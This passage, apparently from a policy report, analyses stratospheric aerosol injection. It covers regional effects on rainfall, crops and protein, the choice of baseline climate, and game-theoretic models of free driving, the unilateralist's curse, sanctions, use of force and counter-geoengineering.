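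Less rain can also mean fewer floods. Adeliyi and Akinsanola (2026), in *Sensitivity of projected Afro-Asian monsoon precipitation to solar radiation management*, found that SAI reduced both average and extreme monsoon rain across Africa and Asia compared with a high-warming future, so fewer people faced heavy rainfall. *South America monsoon lifecycle under SAI and no SAI scenarios* reports that SAI kept the South American rainy season's historical timing and length, but the strength of the rain stayed close to that of the high-warming world.

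In the newest comparison between models, *G6-1.5K-SAI and G6sulfur* (Lee, Visioni and colleagues, 2026), four models simulated the same programme, with equal injections at 30° North and 30° South from 2035 to hold warming at about 1.5 °C. The models agreed closely on the cooling per tonne injected, and all showed land cooling more than the ocean. They differed on how tropical rainfall changes and how much extra Arctic warming remains. Lee and colleagues caution that the cooling figure may be inaccurate despite the agreement, because the models represent the particles in similar ways.

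Crops respond to heat, water and carbon dioxide together, so the countries whose harvests suffer are not always those that lose rain. Eos' *How Could Solar Climate Intervention Strategies Affect Agriculture* describes a study in which holding warming at 1.5 °C improved Indian rice and wheat yields compared with a warmer future, because temperatures stayed in a suitable range, even though rainfall still changed. *Potential impact of stratospheric aerosol injection on horticultural crop suitability in Africa* reports better conditions for mangoes and tomatoes in western and central Africa and worse ones in parts of the south. The area unsuitable for these crops might grow by 7 per cent.

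Clark, Robock and colleagues (2025), in *Stratospheric aerosol climate intervention could reduce crop nutritional value*, looked at protein instead of yield. High levels of carbon dioxide tend to dilute the protein in grain, while moderate warming may raise it, so cooling the planet while carbon dioxide stays high could reduce protein. In one crop model, maize in the 2060s contained 25 per cent less protein in Zambia and 17 per cent less in Malawi with SAI than without it. Malawians get 38 per cent of their protein from maize. Wheat protein rose by 9 per cent in Russia and 7 per cent in the United States.

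The crop models disagree on whether protein would rise or fall globally. Maize protein fell by 3.8 per cent in one model and 2.3 per cent in another, but rose by 0.9 per cent in the third, which responds weakly to temperature. Clark and colleagues used a single run of one climate model, so natural variability could explain some of the national figures. They also note that if SAI raised yields, this might make up for the lost protein.

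### Which climate counts as normal?

A claim that a country would lose from SAI is always relative to another climate, which researchers call the baseline. Irvine and colleagues used the present climate as their baseline, while Harding and colleagues' headline figure compares a cooled world with a hotter one. Boston loses in the Harding estimate because cooling takes away the milder winters that warming would have brought. But the dimming in that study left the world about 0.3 °C warmer than in the 1990s, so Boston would probably have slightly fewer deaths from cold than it had then, making it a small winner against a 1990s baseline.

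*The Choice of Baseline Period Influences the Assessments of the Outcomes* gives an example in which the same simulations lead to opposite conclusions. Three simulated aerosol programmes hold the world at 1.5, 1.0 or 0.5 °C above the pre-industrial level, and the paper looks at their effect on the Atlantic currents that carry warm water north, which warming weakens. Compared with the present day, the programmes with more cooling left the currents stronger. But the currents were stronger still in past decades, when the world was naturally at those cooler temperatures. When each programme is compared with the decade at the same temperature, more cooling appears to go with more weakening.

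In central India, the core of the monsoon region, the size of the change in rainfall depends on the baseline. In Asutosh and colleagues' simulations, summer rain there rose by about 5 per cent in the hotter world and fell by more than 20 per cent with SAI, compared with 2010–2030. They also cite a decline of 10 to 20 per cent in the region's average rainfall between 1950 and 2015. A reliable comparison with the pre-industrial monsoon would need a separate simulation, so the 1950 level stands in for it here. If today's rainfall is 100, rainfall is about 105 in the hotter world and less than 80 with SAI, and it was between 111 and 125 in 1950.

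| Baseline | Global temperature with SAI | Summer rain in central India with SAI |
|---|---|---|
| Today (2010–2030) | About the same | At least 20% less |
| Pre-industrial (1950 for rainfall) | A little over 1 °C warmer | Roughly 28 to 36% less |
| Hotter world without SAI (2070–2090) | 3 to 4 °C cooler | At least 24% less |

In this simulation, the region gets less rain with SAI whichever climate it is compared with, but the effect on heat depends on the comparison. The region is much cooler than in the hotter world without SAI, about as hot as today, and hotter than in the pre-industrial climate. In the hotter world without SAI, it is 5 per cent wetter than today but 5 to 16 per cent drier than in 1950.

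The three baselines suit different purposes. Someone deciding whether to start a programme needs to compare it with the hotter world that would otherwise result. Today's climate is the better guide to disruption, because farmers have invested in wells, seeds and fields that suit it. A country that emitted little could reasonably insist on the pre-industrial climate, since other countries' emissions had already changed its climate. An operator will naturally prefer the hotter world as the baseline, because that credits SAI with all the warming avoided. The choice of baseline would also shape any claim for compensation.

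### What the operator can adjust

An operator can choose the latitude, season and amount of injection, and each choice changes where the gains and losses fall. *Classifying detectability and time of emergence across different Stratospheric Aerosol Injection strategies* (Petchetti and Visioni, 2026) summarises what earlier simulations found about latitude. Injection at the equator keeps most of the haze over the tropics, overcools them and causes the largest fall in rainfall for each degree of global cooling. The loss of tropical rain shrinks progressively as injection moves outwards to 15°, 30° and 60° in both hemispheres. Injection at 60° causes the smallest rainfall loss, but it overcools the Arctic and leaves the tropics too warm.

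In hot, wet countries, the design that relieves heat most also reduces rain the most. This may partly explain why studies of deaths tend to favour strong tropical cooling, while studies of monsoons tend to favour less of it. Lee and colleagues found that injecting at 30° in both hemispheres reduced tropical rainfall less, and cooled the Arctic more, than injecting near the equator in an older experiment. The two experiments also assumed different emissions, so latitude may not account for all of the difference.

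With several injection sites, operators can control the global average temperature, the temperature difference between the hemispheres, and the difference between the equator and the poles. This is much more control than early proposals offered, but it doesn't let operators adjust the temperature of each of nearly 200 countries separately. Controlling temperatures also doesn't prevent changes in rainfall. Asutosh and colleagues cite an analysis of their simulations in which the rain belt still moved about 0.7° of latitude south in summer.

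The season of injection matters because stratospheric winds change through the year. Visioni, MacMartin and colleagues (2019), in *Seasonal injection strategies for stratospheric aerosol geoengineering*, simulated combinations of latitude and season and found that injecting in only one season produced a thicker global haze than spreading the same mass over the whole year. Kallihosur and Bala examined injecting only in whichever hemisphere was having winter, which was meant to push the rain belt towards the summer hemisphere and strengthen its monsoon. If this worked, states could use SAI to seek more rain for particular regions, which would give them another source of disagreement.

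Irvine and colleagues found that once dimming sunlight had offset about half the warming from doubled carbon dioxide, each further step brought less benefit and the share of land with a worsened climate grew. In the simulations in *The Choice of Baseline Period Influences the Assessments of the Outcomes*, injecting 10 million tonnes a year gave 1 °C of cooling, and the next 10 million gave only 0.7 °C. The injection rate therefore has to grow faster than the cooling, while the side effects grow roughly in step with the temperature change. A country that wants a lot of cooling would be asking others to accept those larger side effects.

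### Why it is hard to blame a programme for a drought

Suppose a state begins injecting and the Sahel has a severe drought three years later. Droughts also happen without SAI, as they did in 11 of the 50 years in Haywood and colleagues' simulation. Scientists who study extreme weather usually estimate how much the suspected cause raised the chance of the event. If p₀ is the chance of a dry year without the programme and p₁ the chance with it, the share of the risk attributable to the programme is 1 − p₀/p₁.

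Northern-only injection raises the probability of a dry year from 11/50 (p₀) to 44/50 (p₁), so 75 per cent of the drought risk is attributable to the injection. Niger would have a strong complaint, though it would still rest on a modelled probability. If a balanced programme raised the number of dry years from 11 to 13 in 50, a figure chosen only for illustration, the attributable share would fall to about 15 per cent. Another model might well give a share of zero, or a lower risk of drought with the programme than without it.

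Detecting that a programme exists is much easier. Petchetti and Visioni report that in one earlier study, researchers could distinguish a world with stratospheric aerosol injection from one without it after about five years, using land temperatures alone. In another, researchers could identify within about two years which of seven latitudes an operator acting alone had used. Both studies used simulated climates, in which researchers could compare many runs and knew the cause.

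Petchetti and Visioni trained a statistical program to recognise five injection strategies from yearly averages of temperature, rainfall and sea ice. All five aimed for 1.0 °C above the pre-industrial level from 2035. The program needed 8 to 14 years of injection before it could tell them apart reliably. At its best it was right 87 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. Global temperature was the least useful measure because every strategy had the same target.

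The program was also worse at recognising SAI when it cooled the planet less. When the target was 1.5 °C, which needed less cooling, it could not reliably identify the strategy it recognised best at 0.5 °C. These tests used one climate model with three runs for each strategy, whereas in the real atmosphere there will be only one run and no version without SAI to compare it with. If a state started slowly, as Horton and colleagues suggest one might, its effects would be hardest to identify. If a drought came and its neighbours blamed it, neither side would have much evidence about whether it was responsible.

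## Why might the most eager country decide for everyone?

Since aerosols would help some countries more than others, governments would probably want different amounts of cooling. Even governments with the same interests could read the evidence differently and disagree about whether cooling was worth its risks. Both kinds of disagreement favour the most eager country. A country that would gain from strong cooling could impose it on others that would not. A government that overestimated the benefits might also go ahead, even if every other government able to act had judged them correctly. Economists have mostly modelled the conflicting interests, and philosophers the conflicting judgements.

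### When countries want different amounts

Countries could want very different amounts of cooling. Some economic research finds that growth is fastest where the average temperature is about 13 °C. *Strategic implications of counter-geoengineering* (Heyen, Horton and Moreno-Cruz, 2019) uses that figure to compare a country that averaged 16 °C before industrialisation with one that averaged 10 °C. After 3 °C of warming, the hot country would want 6 °C of cooling and the cool country none. The example is deliberately crude, but it is consistent with other work. *Exploring the stability of solar geoengineering agreements* (Lehmann, 2023) cites research that puts India, Brazil and Indonesia among the countries that would prefer less sunlight, probably at the expense of Germany, Britain, Canada and Russia.

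Weitzman's model reduces each country to one number, the level of cooling it prefers, x. If the actual level is y, the country's loss is:

- λ(y − x) if there is more cooling than it wants;
- (1 − λ)(x − y) if there is less.

The risk weight λ, a number between 0 and 1, is the share of the penalty placed on too much cooling. Weitzman compares too much and too little cooling to the two errors a criminal court can make, convicting an innocent person or acquitting a guilty one, and he thinks too much cooling is probably the worse mistake. He suggests λ = 3/4, "somewhat arbitrarily", which makes a degree too much three times as bad as a degree too little. He also assumes that every country has the same λ, that cooling is free, and that nobody can undo it.

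Take five equally populous countries, A to E, that want 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.0 °C of cooling. Suppose D acts first and cools the planet by 0.6 °C. E wants another 0.4 °C and can add it at no cost, so it does. A, B, C and D then have more cooling than they want, but they can't remove any. If D stops its own flights in protest, E makes up the difference. E has a reason to add more at any level below 1.0 °C, and at 1.0 °C no country can gain by changing what it does, so the outcome is 1.0 °C. In general, the outcome is the highest level of cooling that any country prefers. Weitzman calls the country that prefers it the dominant free driver.

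The table gives each country's loss when λ = 3/4.

| Country | Cooling wanted | Loss with no cooling | Loss with 1.0 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 °C | 0 | 0.75 |
| B | 0.2 °C | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.4 °C | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| D | 0.6 °C | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| E | 1.0 °C | 0.25 | 0 |
| Total | | 0.55 | 2.10 |

Even D, which wants more than half as much cooling as E, would prefer no cooling to 1.0 °C. The preferences of A to D don't affect the outcome, since the planet would cool by 1.0 °C even if they all wanted no cooling. Cooling would fall to 0.6 °C if E dropped out and rise to 1.5 °C if a sixth country wanted that much.

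The value of λ doesn't change the amount of cooling either, but it does determine how bad the outcome is. With λ below 0.44, the five countries together lose less from 1.0 °C of cooling than from none. Free driving always gives the world more cooling than most countries want, but it can still be better than no cooling, a possibility Weitzman allows for in a footnote.

Cutting emissions has the opposite problem. Suppose that avoiding 0.1 °C of warming by cutting emissions costs $100 billion a year and is worth $40 billion a year to each of the five countries. The benefits would total $200 billion, but a country that paid for it alone would lose $60 billion, so each waits for the others. This is free riding, and it leads to smaller cuts than nearly everyone wants. At Smith's estimate of $18 billion a year per degree, the same 0.1 °C of aerosol cooling would cost about $2 billion a year. Any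 one of the five would pay that for a gain of $40 billion, without waiting for the others or needing to ask them. Weitzman calls greenhouse gas emissions the "mother" of all externalities (effects on others that the person causing them doesn't pay for) and geoengineering the "father".

### What happens when cooling has a price

SAI isn't free, and Heyen and colleagues include a cost that rises with the square of the amount a country deploys. They also assume that a country's loss rises with the square of the gap between its actual and preferred temperatures. A country then adds cooling until the benefit of a little more equals its cost. If θ is the ratio of the benefit parameter to the cost parameter, a country acting alone stops at θ/(1 + θ) of the cooling it wants.

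With θ = 9, an illustrative value, country E would stop at 0.9 °C of cooling. The other four countries want less, so they contribute nothing, and E still sets the temperature very close to the level it prefers. As cooling becomes cheaper, θ rises and the outcome approaches Weitzman's 1.0 °C.

The result changes if another country is nearly as eager. Two countries that both wanted 1.0 °C of cooling would each leave part of it to the other. Together they would provide about 0.95 °C, slightly less than the 0.97 °C they would choose jointly. Heyen and colleagues find free driving where preferences differ widely and free riding where they are similar. If cooling is as cheap as Smith's figures suggest, preferences would have to be very close for free riding to matter much.

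The model also assumes that the most eager country is able to act. If only C and D had aircraft, the outcome would be 0.6 °C, unless E could persuade one of them to fly for it. Horton and colleagues think that only the United States and China could complete a large programme against determined opposition, and neither is among the countries listed in Lehmann's summary as wanting less sunlight. The outcome is the highest level wanted by any country that can either fly or recruit someone who can.

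### How large the excess might be

Emmerling and Tavoni (2017) made the first numerical estimate of free driving in *Quantifying Non-cooperative Climate Engineering*, a working paper from the Italian research foundation FEEM. They used WITCH, a model of the world economy, energy system and climate with 13 regions. Each region chooses how far to cut its emissions and, from 2050, how much sulphur to inject. Emmerling and Tavoni ran the model once with all regions maximising the welfare of the whole world and once with each region maximising its own, then repeated both runs without SAI.

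| | Warming in 2100 without SAI | Warming in 2100 with SAI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regions cooperate | 2.8 °C | 2.4 °C | 0.4 °C |
| Each region acts for itself | 3.5 °C | 1.1 °C | 2.4 °C |

Without cooperation, the model's regions injected eight times as much sulphur as the cooperating world, which Emmerling and Tavoni describe as "almost an order of magnitude" too much. These regions also began in 2050, the earliest date the model allowed, while the cooperating world waited until 2075.

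India, the rest of South Asia, South-East Asia and sub-Saharan Africa did nearly all the injecting, because they stand to lose the most from heat in the model. The regions that injected came out ahead, and every other region lost. In 2100, the injections cut the world's climate damage from about $14 trillion to $3 trillion, and $7.5 trillion of the saving went to the injecting regions in Asia and Africa. Those regions still suffered more than half of the remaining damage. Once the side effects of the sulphur were included, the world as a whole was worse off, with the cost of climate change and climate policy rising from 2.8 to 3.2 per cent of global output.

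The injecting regions are among the poorest in the world and are defending themselves against warming that richer countries did most to cause, so they hardly look like bullies. The model also overstates their ability to act, since it treats sub-Saharan Africa as a single decision-maker with its own fleet. Among these regions, only India has an aerospace industry on Horton and colleagues' list.

The peer-reviewed version, *Exploration of the interactions between mitigation and solar radiation management* (Emmerling and Tavoni, 2018), keeps the factor of eight but interprets it more cautiously. It warns that the model can't separate free driving from the failure to cooperate on emissions. Regions that don't cooperate emit more, so they have more warming to cancel. Of the 2.0 °C of extra cooling in the table, 0.7 °C only offsets the extra warming from weaker emission cuts. The other 1.3 °C takes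 the world below the temperature that cooperating regions would choose.

In Weitzman's model, excess injection arises because countries want different temperatures. In a simplified version of Emmerling and Tavoni's model, all countries are identical and still inject too much, because each ignores the side effects on the others. The more countries there are, the more harm each one ignores, and the excess grows almost in proportion to their number. If the sulphur had no side effects, these countries would inject exactly the right amount.

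The outcome therefore depends heavily on how harmful the side effects are, which nobody knows. Emmerling and Tavoni assume that offsetting 3.5 W/m² of forcing, roughly the effect of doubling carbon dioxide, would cost the world 3 per cent of its consumption. They call this estimate fragile, with little or no evidence to support it, and test values from 0.1 to 10 per cent. Milder side effects lead to more injection, and the South Asian regions inject at every value tested.

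The model also assumes unusually potent sulphate. In the 2018 version, the regions that don't cooperate inject 95.5 million tonnes of sulphur over 50 years, or about 4 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year. At the Royal Society's rates, 2.4 °C of cooling would take 19 to 38 million tonnes a year. This difference probably matters less than it seems to, since setting the cost of injection to zero left the results essentially unchanged. The direction of the effect, towards too much cooling, seems fairly safe. In laboratory games with human players, reported by Tavoni (2020) in *Solar geoengineering may lead to excessive cooling and high strategic uncertainty*, total cooling also exceeded the efficient level. The factor of eight is better read as one model's result under one set of guesses. *Identifying stable and effective solar geoengineering coalitions*, by Andreoni, Chiani and colleagues,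 has since compared more than 1,800 possible coalitions in a more detailed framework.

### When governments read the evidence differently

One country could decide for all the others even if they all wanted the same thing. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a hypothetical case in which any of 20 technologically advanced nations could cool the planet with sulphate aerosols. Each considers the matter separately. Nineteen decide against it, but one estimates that the benefits exceed the costs and goes ahead, and the global temperature drops by almost 1 °C. The paper's model assumes that every actor cares only about the common good, so selfishness can't explain the result.

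When many actors can each take a step alone, the one that most overrates its benefits is likely to take it. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse, after the winner's curse in auctions. Armstrong (2016) explains in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that the winner of an auction may have paid too much, since everyone else valued the item less. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, who released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia in 1859 because he thought they would do little harm. Many other people could have done the same and hadn't. The rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland.

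Suppose a cooling programme would do more harm than good, and each government has a probability p of wrongly thinking otherwise. If their errors are independent, the chance that all N governments judge correctly is (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

| Number of actors | Each wrong 1% of the time | Each wrong 5% of the time | Each wrong 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
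| 2 | 2% | 10% | 19% |
| 5 | 5% | 23% | 41% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% | 65% |
| 193 | 86% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

The risk of a mistaken deployment rises with the number of states able to deploy, even if every government is equally careful. If each government independently has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly deciding to deploy, the chance that at least one does so is about 10 per cent with two capable superpowers and about 40 per cent with ten capable states.

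The chance p that a government thinks the plan worthwhile depends on how bad the plan is and how good the evidence is. Bostrom and colleagues model each government's estimate as the true value plus a random error that follows a bell curve. If the true value is −1 and the standard deviation of the errors is 1, p is 16 per cent. With four governments, the chance that at least one acts is about 50 per cent. If better research halved the errors, p would fall to about 2 per cent and the chance that at least one of the four acts would fall to 9 per cent. A mildly harmful plan is much more likely to go ahead than a disastrous one, because a small error is enough to make it look good.

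When any country can act alone, the highest estimate of the benefits determines whether someone acts, and that estimate gets worse as the number of countries grows. This is compatible with Condorcet's result that a jury's collective judgement improves with size if jurors judge independently and are right more often than not, because his result holds for the average estimate.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest several ways to avoid the unilateralist's curse. Governments could share their data and reasoning, though this helps only to the extent that they disagree because they lack information. A government could also assume that it is the most optimistic of all those able to act, and proceed only if the plan still looks good. In a version of the model where the true values are spread around zero, the best threshold for action rises from 0 for a lone actor to 0.54 for two and 1 for four. *Rational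 unilateralists aren't so cursed*, an online reply to the paper, similarly argues that whether the curse affects actors depends on how they reason.

In the model, a majority vote also comes close to the best possible result. If five governments are each wrong 5 per cent of the time, the chance that at least three are wrong is about 0.1 per cent, compared with a 23 per cent chance of a mistake when any one of them can act alone. Bostrom and colleagues leave open who should vote. Limiting the vote to the states that could deploy would exclude nearly everyone whose climate would change, and it might favour enthusiasts, because states that disliked the idea may never have developed the technology. In one of their examples, five nations could each geoengineer the planet and four agree to abide by a vote. The fifth wants to take part but intends to go ahead whatever the result. Bostrom and colleagues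 say this may be a reason to exclude it.

The obvious objection to deferring to the majority is that it would have stopped a good deal of progress, since dissenters often turned out to be right. Bostrom and colleagues mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most people with the same access would presumably have disapproved. They reply that people may remember the successes of lone actors better than the failures, and that deference was once so strong that some rashness was useful. This matters for SAI because a government considering acting alone already faces the threat of sanctions and diplomatic isolation. If those deterrents are strong enough, they may serve the same purpose as a norm against acting alone. But they rely on the government's fear of other states and do not correct its estimate of the benefits.

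### When one refusal is enough

The same arithmetic applies when any one state can block a plan. Suppose a cooling programme would do more good than harm but needs the consent of all 193 members of the United Nations, each of which has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly opposing it. The chance that all of them agree is 0.95^193, or about 1 in 20,000. Even if each state were wrong only 1 per cent of the time, the plan would have just a 14 per cent chance of passing. For an even chance of approval, the error rate would have to be below about 0.4 per cent.

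Bostrom and colleagues point to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a substantive resolution. If each member had a 5 per cent chance of wrongly vetoing a good resolution, it would fail 23 per cent of the time. That is the same as the chance that at least one of five unilateralists with that error rate would carry out a bad plan. Some vetoes reflect national interest, but others may reflect honest mistakes about the common good.

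Requiring unanimity would almost eliminate mistaken deployment, provided that everyone obeyed, but it would also block nearly every deployment that deserved to go ahead. Unless they believe that stratospheric aerosol injection could never be beneficial, people have to weigh these two kinds of error, both of which get worse as the number of states grows.

### How well the assumptions hold

Both arguments rest on simplifications, and relaxing them doesn't always weaken the conclusion. One simplification is to treat differences in what countries want separately from differences in what they believe. In Weitzman's model, each country knows how much cooling suits it. Real governments would have to estimate this from climate models that disagree about rainfall and from mortality figures whose ranges include zero. Suppose five countries would all do best with 0.5 °C of cooling, but their estimates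 typically miss by 0.3 °C (the standard deviation of a bell curve). The highest of the five estimates would average about 0.85 °C, so the planet would be cooled by about 0.35 °C more than any of them needed, even though their interests don't really conflict.

The most eager country might have unusual needs, or it might have made an unusual mistake. Other countries would find it hard to tell which, but their options would depend on the answer. Better evidence could change the mind of a government that had misjudged the effects, but a country that truly needed 1.0 °C might accept less cooling only in return for something else.

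Governments' judgements are unlikely to be independent, because they would rely on the same few climate models and many of the same experts. If ten governments all relied on a single assessment with a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance of a harmful deployment would be 5 per cent, instead of 40 per cent if their errors were independent. But all ten would then be wrong together, and a majority vote would approve the mistake.

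The argument for the curse was also designed for single acts, such as publishing a secret or releasing rabbits, and Bostrom and colleagues say that the curse is milder when others can reverse the step. SAI needs years of preparation and then decades of flights. If three successive governments each had an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly backing it, the chance that all three would do so in any one country would be 1 in 8,000. That figure is too low, because a programme that was already masking a lot of warming would be dangerous to stop abruptly, and a sceptical new government might keep it going for that reason. The argument for the curse applies best to the decision to start.

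Weitzman treats cooling as a single quantity, but a real operator would also choose where to inject. Farley, MacMartin and colleagues note that several independent actors with different aims might act at once. Määttänen, Ravetta and colleagues (2026) simulated such a case in *Idealized modeling of stratospheric aerosol injection deployment scenarios with two non-cooperative actors*. One actor injects at 15° North to return the Northern Hemisphere to its original temperature. The Southern Hemisphere cools less, and the Indian monsoon weakens by about 7 per cent. Thirty years later, a second actor, concerned only with the monsoon, starts injecting at 15° South.

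Both actors get what they want. The second restores the monsoon by adding aerosol to cool the south until the two hemispheres match, so the planet ends up with more cooling than the first actor alone had produced. Määttänen and colleagues used a very simple climate model and assumed that neither actor knew what the other was doing, so the case shows that this outcome is possible but gives little indication of how likely it is. It does suggest that being able to cool each hemisphere separately needn't restrain a free driver, because countries that object to the side effects may find that further cooling is the easiest way to correct them.

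The weakest assumption is that nobody resists. Weitzman made it because he thought it would be hard to cancel another country's cooling, and he says his model would have no defined outcome if anyone could do so freely. SRM360 calls the free-driver picture idealised because it leaves out sanctions and other pressures on a state acting alone. Heyen and colleagues find that the free driver's preferred level of cooling is no longer stable once other countries can warm the planet in response.

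Lehmann describes two blocs that can each cool or warm the planet and that both regard intervention as risky. One wants the world 2 °C cooler and the other wants it 1 °C warmer. In Weitzman's model, the planet would cool by 2 °C. In Lehmann's, the first bloc cools it by 1.67 °C and the second warms it by 1.33 °C, for a net cooling of 0.33 °C. If the blocs had agreed on that temperature, they could have reached it with a ninth of the intervention.

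## How would other countries respond?

The free-driver prediction assumes that other countries put up with the result, but governments could protest, impose sanctions, start programmes of their own, try to cancel the cooling or attack the aircraft. These responses would restrain a deployer only if they threatened to harm it more than the cooling would benefit it. The deployer would also have to believe the threat, and every response except protest is expensive for the country that makes it.

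### Why acting alone might not pay

Horton (2011), in *Geoengineering and the Myth of Unilateralism*, argued that the fear of one state acting alone was "largely misplaced" and came from unexamined assumptions. He thought states considering stratospheric aerosol injection would face more pressure to cooperate than to act alone, which he called the "logic of multilateralism".

In a 2024 article for SRM360, Horton imagines the United States announcing a global programme without warning. Other states would probably consider it illegitimate and retaliate, with penalties that could extend to military strikes, and some might start rival programmes. The deployer would also pay tens of billions of dollars a year for its own programme. Horton's argument rests on the contrast already described between immediate burdens on the deployer and slow, shared benefits.

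Horton's point about shared benefits is weaker than it looks. Sharing them doesn't reduce the deployer's own, because one country's cooler summers take nothing away from another's. In the earlier example, a country gained $40 billion a year from 0.1 °C of cooling that cost about $2 billion. It would go ahead unless it expected penalties worth more than $38 billion a year. Horton's case therefore depends mainly on the penalties and the delay.

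The penalties would depend on how many countries objected, and that depends on the amount of cooling. In the five-country example, with λ = 3/4, the opposition to country E grows with each step:

| Cooling | Worse off than with no cooling | Better off |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 °C | A | B, C, D, E |
| 0.4 °C | A, B | C, D, E |
| 0.6 °C | A, B, C | D, E |
| 1.0 °C | A, B, C, D | E |

Every other country would have a reason to punish E if it took all the cooling it wanted, but only A would if E stopped at 0.2 °C. Fear of sanctions could therefore persuade an eager country to accept less cooling without giving up the programme.

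Sanctions also have a free-rider problem. They hurt the countries that impose them, so each objecting country would rather leave them to others. Horton suggests that governments could agree on a joint response and announce it in advance, so that anyone considering deployment knows the consequences.

The threat of sanctions would weaken once a programme was under way, because forcing the operator to stop could cause a termination shock that would also hit the countries that had opposed the programme. Sanctions would therefore work best during the years of preparation, which would be shorter if the programme began with converted airliners.

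A rival programme would only add to the cooling, so it would be a poor response from a country that thinks there is already too much. A country might still start one to correct an imbalance between the hemispheres or to gain a say in the first programme.

### States with other aims

Horton's comparison assumes that the deployer wants a cooler climate. Möller and Young (2026), in *Why we need to explore conflict and competition around solar geoengineering*, argue that researchers should start from rivalry between states. They regard "rogueness" as a defining feature of the present system, not as the behaviour of a few exceptions in an orderly one, as the usual talk of "rogue" actors implies. A state might use SAI to gain an advantage over its rivals or to show its power. They cite a British security think tank's suggestion that Russia might be interested in disruptive injections for political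 reasons. They also note that members of the US Congress have often asked whether rival powers are studying the technology, rather than whether it would help the climate.

Many scientists argue that stratospheric aerosol injection would make a useless weapon, because nobody could aim it and it would harm the user too. Möller and Young answer that states have built other weapons that are hard to aim, including biological and chemical ones, and that threatening to use or withhold a technology is also a form of coercion. Harm to the user doesn't rule out such threats either, since nuclear-armed states have long threatened acts that would devastate themselves. For *Scientific models versus power politics* (2024), Corry, McLaren and Kornbech interviewed national security professionals, who compared solar geoengineering with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

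Möller and Young also fear accidents. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov decided that a satellite warning of five incoming American missiles was a malfunction and did not pass it on. They credit luck and intuition with preventing a war that night, and suggest safeguards such as the hotline between Washington and Moscow. In *It's Not the Climate, Stupid* (2024), McLaren also thinks globally coordinated use is unlikely, especially since Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

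A state seeking leverage would not need to wait years for a benefit, because a credible threat to release aerosols could win concessions before the first flight. Part of Horton's argument depends on that delay and would not apply to such a state. Sanctions would also have less effect on a state already under them.

However, Möller and Young rely on analogies and expert opinion, and they give no estimate to support their claim that states are as likely to use the technology for other strategic purposes as for the climate. A hostile programme would also be slow and conspicuous. In Haywood and colleagues' simulations, the northern-only injection that dried the Sahel used 5 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year. Delivering that much would take about 160 aircraft, based on Smith and Wagner's figures. A government that wanted to harm its rivals would have quicker and cheaper ways to do it. Threats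 and bluffs seem a more realistic danger than a sustained hostile programme.

### Would anyone use force?

Martin and Moore (2025), in *Geoengineering Wars and Atmospheric Governance*, describe how a dispute might escalate. A government announces a programme despite international objections. Other governments try diplomacy, take the matter to the UN Security Council and impose increasingly harsh sanctions. If the first government still goes ahead, countries that fear losing their monsoon may regard the programme as a threat to their security and attack.

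The UN Charter allows force without the target's consent only when the Security Council authorises it or in self-defence against an armed attack. A state capable of SAI would probably have an ally with a veto on the Council, and spraying sulphur is not an armed attack as lawyers now understand the term. But governments have stretched the idea of self-defence before. Several Western states now accept that a cyber operation with grave enough effects could count as an armed attack, and in the early 2000s the United States claimed a right to strike hostile regimes that were developing weapons of mass destruction, even if no attack was imminent. Martin and Moore expect similar arguments about SAI and conclude that the law would do little to prevent a war, which they consider a significant risk but not inevitable.

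Weak law makes an attack easier to justify but doesn't give anyone a reason to attack. Parker, Horton and Keith (2018), in *Stopping Solar Geoengineering Through Technical Means*, think most governments would consider military action disproportionate, particularly against a great power, where it could start a much larger war. They mention cyber-attacks, espionage and disinformation as possible steps between sanctions and open conflict. Destroying the aircraft of a programme that had run for decades would expose the attacker's own country to termination shock. Force is therefore most plausible against a weaker state, before flights begin or soon afterwards, and in that case sanctions would often be enough.

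### Cancelling the cooling

Opponents could also try to cancel the cooling by technical means, known as counter-geoengineering. Parker and colleagues describe two approaches. A state could warm the planet by releasing a greenhouse gas such as difluoromethane, which lasts about five years in the air, or engineered particles with a very thin metal coating that would let sunlight in but trap outgoing heat. Or it could target the haze itself, by adding a chemical base that reacts with the sulphate or a material that makes the particles clump together and fall. Nobody has developed any of these methods.

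The threat would deter a deployer only if the method were cheap compared with the damage the threatening state expected from SAI, did little harm to health and the environment, and faded about as quickly as the aerosols. Sulphur hexafluoride, a powerful greenhouse gas, would not meet the last condition because it stays in the air for more than 3,000 years. Even difluoromethane would outlast the aerosols, which last one to two years. If the deployer gave in and stopped, the remaining gas would add to the warming that followed.

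Releasing greenhouse gases to counter the cooling could bring back the old temperature but not the old rainfall. Parker and colleagues prefer methods that remove the haze, partly because these create no new warming and might look less hostile.

A simple game shows how a threat to cancel the cooling could work. Country E loses 0.25 without cooling, and country A loses 0.75 from 1.0 °C of it. The game leaves out the other three countries. Flying costs E 0.05, and A can cancel all the cooling for 0.10. If E flies, A will cancel, because 0.10 is less than 0.75. E then loses 0.30, the original 0.25 plus the cost of flying, so it does better not to fly. A can therefore prevent the cooling without ever having to cancel it. If cancelling cost A 0.80, A would lose less by accepting the cooling, so E would fly.

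Such a veto could be useful, because countries could refuse to let a state cool the planet until it promised to cut its emissions. But a single country could also block a programme that nearly everyone wanted, or demand concessions for allowing it. Each side might also misjudge how determined the other was and keep raising its dose. Parker and colleagues note that such a contest would unfold over months or years, leaving more time to negotiate than a nuclear crisis does.

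In Heyen and colleagues' model, both countries act at the same time and can sign either a moratorium, under which neither intervenes, or a deployment treaty, under which they choose the cooling that is best for the two together. The table shows the results of their formulas for A and E, with θ = 9 as before. These formulas measure losses differently, so the figures are not comparable with those in the previous example.

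| Situation | Cooling | E's loss | A's loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cannot warm the planet and E acts alone | 0.90 °C | 0.10 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| A can warm the planet and they have no treaty | 0.47 °C | 2.77 | 2.24 | 5.01 |
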